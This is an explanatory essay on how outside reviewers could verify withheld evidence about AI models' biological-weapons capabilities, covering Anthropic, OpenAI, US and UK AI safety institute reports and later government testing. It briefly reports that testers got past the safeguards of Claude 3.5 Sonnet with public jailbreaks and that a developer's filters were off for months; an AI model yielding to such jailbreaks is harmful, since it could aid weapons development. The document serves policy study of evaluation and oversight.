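# Independent verification of withheld evidence about AI and biological weapons

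## Why evidence on AI and biological weapons is withheld, and what verifying it means

Companies that build large AI models test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish their conclusions and some of the scores, but usually withhold the test questions, transcripts of the model's responses and the testers' attack scenarios, partly because this material could help an attacker. In independent verification, an outside reviewer, either a person or an organization, examines the withheld material and tells the public what conclusions that material supports. This public statement is called an attestation.

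On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (the safety report that a developer issues with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. These are the same model with different restrictions. Fable is for general use, while Mythos answers more questions about biology and is available to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that the model could not replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It said the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, misjudged how reliable its own technical advice was, and made errors that took expertise to catch.

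The card supports this with ratings. In expert red-teaming, specialists planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help and scored that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that only a few experts could offer. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The card includes the scale, the ratings and a summary of the comments, but not the scenarios or transcripts, so a virologist outside the company cannot tell whether the model's errors were fundamental or would have gone away with a better question. Outside experts took part in the red-teaming and outside firms helped build some of the tests, but no outside body reported on whether the biological conclusion was right.

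The conclusion may well be right, and the ratings fit it, but readers have to take the most important part on trust. Ho and Berg (2025) had already met the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, where they reviewed eight developers' biological tests and found that they could do little more than take the companies' word.

### The basic terms

Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to make a biological weapon beyond what they could do without it. A model that only repeats what a textbook or a simple web search would give therefore scores 0 on Anthropic's scale, even if its answer looks alarming.

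An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, gives the example of an al-Qaeda leader who started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical books and journals, though the planned attack never happened. The center's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) also defines a narrower class, the "information hazard of concern", for material that someone could misuse with little or no modification and with broad consequences. This class is more useful for deciding what to withhold, because many ordinary facts about viruses are information hazards in the broader sense.

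Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from helping with weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one such filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to enhance the chikungunya virus. Testers use a helpful-only version of a model, which is trained not to refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do and because safeguards sometimes fail. Anthropic's red-teamers generally worked with an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which still occasionally refused.

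A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon of this kind. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, and it puts the model below CB-2.

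A good example of an attestation concerns a different risk, the automation of AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little danger of this kind. The reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark each place where their opinion rested on material the public could not see. Readers still cannot inspect that evidence, but they learn who looked at it and how much they saw.

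### The kinds of evidence

Question-and-answer tests are the most common kind and the easiest to report. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own specialities; Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. By Ho and Berg's count in mid-2025, such tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A developer can safely publish the score but has reason to withhold the questions, because a few may be hazardous and all of them lose their value once models have trained on them.

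In agent tasks, a model carries out a long piece of work instead of answering one question. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The model's output is the greater hazard here because a high-scoring answer would read much like a plan. The same concern applies even more strongly to red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic's experts rated the attack scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible. If they were right, nobody should publish those scenarios, which is enough to justify the company's refusal to do so.

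Controlled trials with people measure uplift directly. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial with the usual design, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the Claude group did much better. The finished plans are clearly hazardous, and the rubric is too, because it shows which steps matter.

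All these tests are based on a threat scenario in which an assumed attacker, with certain skills and resources, follows a certain route. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues for describing the assumed attacker in more detail, so that outsiders can see whether a test fits the danger it is supposed to measure. A developer could often do this without revealing the route, which is the hazardous part of the scenario.

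The last kind of evidence comes from real users. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, and the specifics of the agents and techniques. It said this was partly because the researchers were working scientists, it did not assert that they meant harm, and naming them could put them in danger. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also attributed the withholding partly to the company's uncertainty about the researchers' aims. That is a decent reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether a given project looked more like vaccine research or weapons research, and the significance of the cases depends on that. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance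 and cyber attacks*, quoted an X user who dismissed the report as "more stuff that cannot be verified".

### Danger, commerce, classification and contamination

Aside from protecting individuals, developers and governments have four main reasons for withholding evidence, and each calls for a different remedy.

Developers most readily cite danger as their reason for withholding evidence. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, draws on expert discussions and sorts test information into three tiers of disclosure according to how dangerous it is. Besides information hazards, it warns of attention hazards, meaning that a report may give people the idea of misusing AI even if it contains no useful instructions. Because some dangers pass, the brief would allow wider sharing of a specific weakness in a model once the developer has fixed it, or after a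 set period such as twelve months. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may decide to publish little beyond an overall level of risk.

Ho and Berg accept that danger explains some of the gaps but doubt that it explains all of them. Their best example is a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That baseline score was 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. The scale may have run past 100%, but Anthropic did not give its range. Knowing a test's maximum score seems unlikely to help an attacker. The same is true of knowing who did the red-teaming and whether testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, two details that developers often left out.

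Companies keep training data, and the methods they use to get the best performance from their models, secret for commercial reasons. In a February 2026 report on sabotage by AI models, Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting text. Either the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive material without enough public benefit. Anthropic also said it would ask its reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Commercial secrecy is the easiest kind to get around, since a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement and does not compete with the company can usually see the material.

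Signing a confidentiality agreement does not give a reviewer access to classified information. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know things about the plans and intentions of hostile groups that companies do not, and a test that draws on this knowledge may become classified. FedScoop reported that the US Department of Homeland Security has suggested training evaluators on specific high-risk materials if they pass background checks or obtain security clearances. Without some such arrangement, a reviewer may examine everything a company holds and still not know whether the company tested for the right threats.

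One reason for withholding test questions, contamination, has nothing to do with weapons. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may have learned the answers, and its score no longer measures ability. SecureBio therefore puts marker text in its tests and checks for leaks, keeps the solutions to its private tests from the companies, and reports only summary scores so that nobody can tune a model to particular tasks. Companies may not train on any part of the tests. When Anthropic had one of its own models review its August 2026 risk report, the review noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The risk of contamination justifies keeping even harmless questions from the public, but not from a reviewer who will not pass them on.

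### What a reviewer could verify

"Independently verified" can mean at least four things, and they need different skills and different access.

A reviewer might confirm only that the evidence exists, meaning that the tests were run on the right version of the model and that the published numbers match the records. This is similar to an auditor's work, and it should include looking for what the developer left out. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company later discovered that its biological filters had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 50,000 people and some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's own search found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company revised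 the February rating from "very low" to "low". A critic who checked the February report's reasoning line by line could not have found this problem, because the company had not considered those platforms.

Specialists have to judge whether the tests were sound. They would check whether the task resembles what a real attacker would have to do, whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, and whether the grading rewards the right things. Anthropic doubts one of its own tests, in which the model designs DNA fragments, and plans to drop it. The automatic grader can pass designs that would not function in biology and fail others that might. An outside biologist with access to the tasks and grading rules might find similar faults in tests that the company still trusts.

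Verification also means checking whether the results support the conclusion. The Mythos 5.1 card contains evidence against its own verdict. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests that the model made up for scarce expertise. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, but it pointed to the specialists' modest remaining edge and gave more weight to the weaknesses that its red-teamers had found. That judgement is defensible, but a reviewer with the transcripts could assess whether those weaknesses were serious enough to justify it. Anthropic had already called its verdict on the previous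 model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones.

The decision to release a model is separate from the evidence about what it can do. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. A reviewer could accept every test result, agree that the model falls below CB-2, and still think the release unwise, or think the safeguards needlessly strict on medical researchers. The company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, The Next Web reported. By the company's own account, its models may give significant uplift and still not meet the new test. A correct finding that a model is below the threshold therefore doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place. That judgment takes more than expertise in virology,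 because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and in exchange for what.

### Who should do the verifying

The experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025 suggested publishing findings for accountability and sharing the sensitive details with selected people through protected channels, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The competing proposals differ mainly over who those people should be.

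- Some favour government institutes, above all CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and its British counterpart, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), and Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported growing calls for government review to replace today's voluntary consultations.
- Others rely on specialist evaluators that developers hire, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts contractors as second parties and keeps the term "third-party" for people who stand further off.
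- National academies and expert scientific boards could lend the standing of working scientists who have no stake in the model's release.
- Overseers with security clearances, on the pattern of the bodies that supervise intelligence agencies, could read everything in secret and report in public.
- Against all of these stands the view that developers should simply publish more, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that fuller public reporting would let a much wider range of experts find the faults in a test.

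## The case for government institutes: the joint US and UK test reports of 2024

Companies compete to release AI models, so they have a reason to want good results from their own safety tests. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Britain's Rishi Sunak (2023) objected that the only people testing the models for safety worked for the companies developing them, and said that developers should not mark their own homework. He announced a state institute to test the models, now UK AISI. The United States set up its counterpart, US AISI, at about the same time and renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

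In late 2024 the US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published a long technical report on each. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the reports matter now as early examples of what a government was willing to tell the public about AI and biology.

### The argument for a public body

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes the case more fully than the speech. Only a few private organizations were evaluating the most advanced models, most of that work happened inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. A government body has no product to sell, so it can test "independent of commercial pressures". UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a blog post from October 2024, applies the same argument to the choice of tests. A company that chooses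 its own tests also chooses which risks to leave untested, even if it reports its results honestly.

The government also argued that national security tests need "very sensitive knowledge" that only states have. UK AISI explained that interpreting a test score requires working out how a given ability could lead to actual harm, and that a detailed account of this often depends on secret information about methods of attack and the people who might use them. Private reviewers will find this government advantage the hardest to match.

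In 2024 the advantage was smaller in practice than in theory. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the models ran on the companies' computers and that the British testers did not type classified information into them. They used substitutes. "Instead of asking about a dangerous virus, you can ask about some harmless virus," said Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on one could do the same for the other. Testers can still use secret knowledge to choose the substitute, but the result then depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real thing, and an outsider who sees neither cannot judge that.

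American plans for classified biological testing had barely begun when the joint reports came out. In an October 2024 memorandum, the White House (2024) put US AISI in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release, including tests for biological risks. It gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop classified testing for cyberattacks. For biology, it gave agencies 210 days to produce a roadmap and the Department of Energy 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap was meant partly to ensure that the tests weren't mistaken for work on offensive weapons, a concern that hardly arises when a company tests its own chatbot. The biology deadlines fell in May and July 2025, months after both joint reports.

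The last argument for government institutes is legitimacy. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told TIME that decisions about dangerous models should rest with a public-interest body "genuinely representing people", and that governments were the only legitimate source of such decisions. Her argument is stronger on who should decide than on who should report. Voters can hold an institute to account only for what they can see, and according to TIME, UK AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The institute also had no legal power to demand access, which remains a weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

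### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI had tested a version of it beforehand and given the company their initial findings. They published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the public got access to the model.

The account of the methods describes the testing time only as "a limited period of access". UK AISI estimated that a light, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, while a deep round with full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. The published biology results from the Sonnet exercise all came from light, automated tests.

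Only US AISI reported its biology results. For UK AISI, which had about ten times the budget of its American partner, the report says only: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." It gives no reason. The sentence implies that British findings existed, but doesn't indicate whether they were reassuring, alarming or inconclusive. The trade publication MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) highlighted the omission on the day of the report's release.

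US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. It preferred this to textbook-style tests because models already matched experts on many of those, so a slightly higher score would have meant little. LAB-Bench also included scores from biologists with doctorates as a human baseline. The main tests covered five of the eight question sets, 1,166 questions in all. US AISI considered three of the five especially relevant to biological risk: those on DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning (assembling and copying pieces of DNA), and laboratory protocols.

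The human experts had been free to use software on the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI made the comparison fairer by giving the models a Python interpreter with ordinary packages for handling DNA data. It also required the models to answer every question. The humans had been allowed to decline, so the institute gave them the score of a random guess for each question they declined. It also ran the same tests on the previous Sonnet 3.5 and on OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

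The tools made the biggest difference. Without them, the new Sonnet scored well below the experts on everything except reading data tables. With them, it did slightly better than the experts on sequences, although the tools had no clear effect on cloning. US AISI concluded that testing with tools is more accurate when tools help, because real users have them too. This is probably the most useful finding in the biology part, because a reassuring score from a model tested on its own can stop being valid once somebody installs free software.

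The text on biology gives no percentage scores, so readers have to measure the bars on a chart to find out how far Sonnet fell below the experts. The cyber part of the same report gives many, such as 32.5% of one set of 40 challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The danger of publishing biology scores can't explain the difference, because anyone could download the biology questions and run them.

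US AISI wrote that multiple-choice tests are most informative when a model does badly, and that other methods are needed once a model reaches expert level. It suggested open-ended questions, better tools and, above all, trials in which people carry out laboratory tasks with and without AI. It also acknowledged that it had tested only practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons or help with plainly dangerous activities, so its other findings should be read with that limit in mind.

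### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed on 18 December, and UK AISI again withheld its biology findings, in the same words as before. US AISI reused the five LAB-Bench sets with slightly more software packages. This time, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted in the biology tests, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary for general readers.

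The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff worked around the tool and formatting problems by changing prompts and adding simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many tests. They made no claims about any other version of o1, including, on a strict reading, the one released to the public.

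The table sets out how both models compared with the human experts. The models had software tools for the first two sets.

| Question set | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Somewhat weaker |
| Molecular cloning | 33 | Significantly weaker | Weaker, but level when 20 attempts voted |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
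| Figures in research papers | 181 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

Surprisingly, o1 did worse than Sonnet on sequences, although it is the later model. Tools mattered most on that set and o1 had trouble using them, so the cause may be a problem with the early version of o1 rather than its grasp of biology, but the report can't show which.

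Two additions to the method show how much a headline result depends on how the test is run. In the first, US AISI put each cloning question to o1 twenty times and took the most frequent answer. That raised the model's score from below the experts' to roughly level with it, though the set has only 33 questions, so the standard error on a score can be almost nine percentage points. A patient user could do the same at home. US AISI did not try it on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

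The second addition, by contrast, mostly lowered scores. US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. The drop suggests that the models had benefited from eliminating wrong options. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. Exact-match grading counts such an answer as a failure, though a biologist might find it nearly as useful as the right one.

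US AISI concluded that it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real-world risk, because there were no better test questions and no laboratory trial showing that the model helped people.

### How far a reader could judge the danger

US AISI's own caveat already limits what readers can infer about weapons from its scores, and Ho and Berg give reasons to discount the scores further. LAB-Bench draws on published information about general biology, and its makers did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. For the protocol questions, they inserted errors into public protocols and asked the model to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real laboratory mistakes, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A high score on such a test would not show that a model could help anyone make a weapon, though a low score is mildly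 reassuring.

The comparisons with other models have a different problem, because a model can match the reference models and still be a concern. The summary of the o1 tests describes the model as largely "on par with the reference models" across the three areas tested. One of those reference models was o1-preview, which OpenAI had already rated a medium risk for chemical and biological weapons. The reference models also change. The upgraded Sonnet, the subject of the November report, was a reference model in December. If each new model is only a little better than the last, a long run of reports could describe every one of them as comparable while the underlying ability rose a great deal.

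OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) said much more about the danger than the government report did. It rated o1 a medium risk, on the grounds that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It said o1 could not enable non-experts to reproduce one, because they would lack hands-on laboratory skills.

Much of the evidence for this came from expert evaluations rather than multiple-choice tests. Forty-six biology experts compared the model's answers to questions about biological threats with answers written by human experts. A research version of o1, without the final safety training, won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out. Six biologists worked with the model for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security firm, tried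 to design new chemical and biological threats with the model's help in 34 scenarios. They rated 22 of the scenarios medium risk and 12 low risk, and found no significant uplift in designing new threats that would work.

OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium but not one rated high. The company therefore had an obvious interest in the medium rating, which was the claim that most needed an outside check. The biology part of the joint report does not discuss that rating. US AISI ran its own test alongside OpenAI's but did not say whether OpenAI had drawn the right conclusion from its evidence. The institutes acted as evaluators and verified almost nothing that OpenAI had withheld.

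The two documents overlap on one test. OpenAI used the same 108 protocol questions, reworded to require short written answers, and collected a new baseline from 19 scientists with doctorates. It also found that o1 scored below the experts. This is a small piece of independent confirmation from a test that contained nothing secret.

Publishing numbers also lets other people catch mistakes in them. In the summary of the o1 report, the model solves 36% of UK AISI's "apprentice"-level cyber tasks, but in the technical report the figure is 46%. Anyone who reads both can see that one is wrong and ask about it. If UK AISI's biology results contained a similar mistake, no reader could have found it.

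### Why the institutes gave no verdict

Both reports open with a warning against treating the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes described their findings as preliminary and partial, and noted that judging a risk requires more than measuring what the model can do. It also requires estimating, for example, how many people want to use the model for harm and what other obstacles they face.

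This was already policy. A year earlier, the UK government had written that its institute would not designate any system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It hoped instead for something like an early warning system. UK AISI considered the science too young for certification and advised against strong claims based on automated tests alone. Irving told TIME that the science was not good enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and that some of the experiments that would raise confidence could be done only inside the companies.

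That reasoning justifies not certifying a model as safe. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. The institutes also expected users to find better techniques than theirs. But US AISI could still have given a view on the danger. It could have said whether it thought OpenAI's "medium" rating was reasonable, or how confident it was that a novice would gain little from o1. Intelligence agencies routinely make judgements like these and state how uncertain they are.

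The reports' caution may have been partly diplomatic. UK AISI depended on the companies' goodwill for access, and Irving told TIME that it is hard to avoid preserving good relations "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". Nothing shows that this softened the wording of either report, but a reader can't rule it out from the text, because scientific caution alone could have led to much the same disclaimer.

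The institutes gave no verdict, so readers reached their own. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, found the Sonnet report alarming. It cited the finding that Sonnet with tools could match or beat experts on DNA and protein sequences, and argued that this could help someone engineer a harmful biological agent. It also criticized the safeguards. US AISI had got past them in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and UK AISI had found that testers could routinely get around them. The group called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination", and said that in any other industry a product that failed like this would face a recall. It wanted Congress to at least authorize US AISI formally so that the work could continue.

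The half about safeguards is well supported. The institutes reported the failures fairly plainly, though they added that refusals are not a developer's only protection and that these results alone were not enough to determine the model's risk. The biological half is overstated. Sonnet was slightly better than experts on one set of multiple-choice questions about general molecular biology, and significantly worse on three of the other four. US AISI had not asked it about weapons. The published tests did not measure dangerous capability, so the Center for AI Policy had to assume it.

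An equally careless reader could have drawn the opposite conclusion, that the model was safe. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the short summary that most people would have seen, puts Sonnet "significantly below measured human expert baselines in most instances". The next bullet point adds that the model sometimes outperformed the experts when it had tools, but the biology summary doesn't mention that the tests left out weapons knowledge. That caveat is at the end of the biology section in the technical report.

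Models have since surpassed the expert baselines. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a later survey of the leading models, says that they now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions, on writing protocols and on laboratory troubleshooting. That is a far stronger public statement about biology than UK AISI made about Sonnet or o1, and it concerns the leading models as a group instead of one company's product before its release. Such models are also past the point at which, according to US AISI in 2024, multiple-choice scores are no longer enough and laboratory trials with people are needed. UK AISI has described human trials as slow, hard to design and impractical to run for every area of concern, so they are difficult to fit into the few weeks before a company releases a model.

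## Government testing since 2025: classified work and short public summaries

The US government has tested many more AI models since the joint reports of 2024, but it has published much less about each one. Its testers now have more to work with, including models with the safeguards removed and agreements that allow classified work, yet the public record on biology has shrunk. In 2024 US AISI published its methods and charts of its results. In 2026 the public got only one paragraph about GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own system card, and nothing in the card for GPT-6 Astra.

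### A new name and better access

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed US AISI as CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". He presented the change as a relief for companies that regulation had held back. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that people generally expected a shift from AI safety to AI acceleration. Biology still remained part of CAISI's work, because Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks and gave cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples. He also wanted it to assess foreign models, and those assessments make up much of what it has published since.

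On 5 May 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that both agreements had since been updated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that had not yet been released.

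Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, so refusals are less likely to hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers could ask the real questions instead of the harmless substitutes that UK AISI used in 2024. NIST did not say whether anyone has done this for biology, which its announcement does not mention.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part in testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. US AISI set it up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. CAISI has few well-known biologists of its own, so most of its authority on weapons probably comes from the taskforce.

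According to NIST, the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within the government. NIST does not include informing the public in this list. Confidential testing can still do a lot of good, since developers can fix faults before release and officials can prepare for what a model can do. But it does not let outsiders know what the withheld evidence supports, so it is not verification in that sense.

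### How many of the 40 evaluations are public

NIST published no list of the evaluations, so any count is rough. The two joint reports of 2024 are public, and so is an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July 2026, after the announcement, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. There may be a few other public evaluations. Only the 2024 reports appear to have a section measuring biological ability, which would be two out of more than 40 evaluations, or under 5%.

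That figure somewhat overstates the gap. The 40 evaluations may cover fewer than 40 models, because CAISI also tests models after release and may test the same one twice. Some evaluations probably had no biological part. A report on an unreleased model would also reveal a company's plans. Still, CAISI hasn't said how many of the 40 covered biology, though it could do so without helping anyone build a weapon.

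The later reports are about Chinese models. CAISI needs the five American developers to keep giving it unreleased models, but it doesn't rely on DeepSeek for early access, so it risks little by publishing a critical report on DeepSeek's models.

### The finding on GPT-5.5

The fullest public statement about CAISI's recent work on biology is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, dated 23 April 2026. CAISI had access to a version of the model representative of the launch version, and to another with "reduced refusals". The card describes the test and its result in two sentences. CAISI worked with unnamed government partners to examine whether the models could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. Its testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in the relevant biological capabilities compared with "the GPT-5 helpful-only model".

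This is better in one respect than anything in the 2024 reports, because CAISI's scenarios apparently resembled the danger much more closely than general questions about laboratory biology do. But almost every phrase in the result needs careful reading.

The strength of the evidence behind "did not indicate" depends on how thorough the testing was. The card doesn't give the number of scenarios, the length of the test, how the testers scored the answers or how hard they tried to draw out the model's full abilities. Without those details, the phrase could describe the result of a week's work by ten specialists or an afternoon with a script.

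"Broad" may be the most important word, because it doesn't rule out a narrow increase. A narrow increase could matter because, as OpenAI explains elsewhere in the card, errors compound over the steps of a biological project, so one step that usually fails can hold back the whole project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert using a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps but only 10% of the time at a fifth. The whole project succeeds about 7% of the time. A new model that raises the four easy steps to 95% brings a broad increase, and the project's success rate rises to 8%. A model that raises only the hard step, to 90%, brings a narrow increase, and the project's success rate rises to 59%. CAISI may have looked for a narrow increase and found none, but the sentence would be true whether or not it did.

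CAISI's test was about experts. OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biology: High covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, and Critical covers help to experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can complete the whole process without people. CAISI's result therefore bears mainly on Critical and provides very little evidence about the risk from novices.

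GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI released several models between it and the one tested. Comparing against an older model makes it less likely that a series of small gains goes unnoticed, as it could have in 2024, but it still doesn't establish an absolute level of capability. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High in biology, so "no broad increase" means no broad increase over a model that the company thought might help a novice make a known weapon.

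CAISI may also have compared models that differed in how often they refused requests. The reference model, GPT-5, was "helpful-only", while the card describes GPT-5.5 as having "reduced refusals". These terms may mean the same thing, but if GPT-5.5 still refused some requests and GPT-5 did not, the comparison would have understated GPT-5.5's capabilities and therefore its risk. This is plausible because when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the outer biological filters off, the model still refused so often on one set of tasks that the refusals limited the analysis.

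The paragraph also doesn't cover every way of running the model. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model using more computing power for each answer. On OpenAI's test of hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print, the ordinary version fell short of the experts' 80%, not counting refusals, and Pro scored 81.67%. On a set of general biochemistry tests, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.35 percentage points, and Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 8.29. These gains are small and fit CAISI's conclusion reasonably well, but a reader can't tell whether CAISI tried the Pro setting.

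Finally, OpenAI published the finding, so it is a developer's account of what a reviewer found, which is weaker than an attestation from the reviewer. The section doesn't make clear whether CAISI wrote the sentences, approved them or only saw them. A misstatement seems unlikely, since CAISI could contradict it and OpenAI wants good relations with the government. OpenAI could much more easily have left out a qualification, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

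In its entry, immediately before CAISI's in the same card, SecureBio gave its testing dates, 2 to 9 April, and reported that the later of two pre-release versions exceeded all expert human scores on its question-and-answer tests. It hadn't systematically tested whether users could get round the safeguards. It concluded that the model's potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This does not contradict CAISI's finding, because GPT-5 may already have been useful to experts and GPT-5.5 may not have been much more so. But because of the wording, only CAISI's finding would reassure someone who read it alone.

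Judging by CAISI's result, GPT-5.5 was probably not a large improvement across the board for experts over a model about eight months older. The result doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 was safe, and CAISI did not claim that it was.

### The missing finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Neither the card nor the appendices OpenAI added later that month mention CAISI, and OpenAI does not explain why. SecureBio is the only outside evaluator of the model's biological abilities. UK AISI contributed tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can monitor its reasoning, but none on biology.

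Leaving out Astra mattered because OpenAI rated it High in biology and, for the first time with any model, Critical in cybersecurity. The biology rating was based partly on new tests whose thresholds the company called preliminary, so an outside opinion on them would have been useful.

The card doesn't show whether CAISI tested Astra. CAISI may not have tested it, or may have classified the results, finished too late for the card, or agreed with OpenAI to keep the results private. The cybersecurity part of the card doesn't mention CAISI, even though the government was pressing hardest for early access in that area. It would be odd if the government had ignored the first model that OpenAI rated Critical there, so a change in what gets published seems likelier than a complete lack of testing.

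When UK AISI withheld its biology findings in 2024, it told readers that it had some. OpenAI would have lost nothing by saying the same about CAISI, and it would have ruled out the worst explanation, that CAISI had no biology findings.

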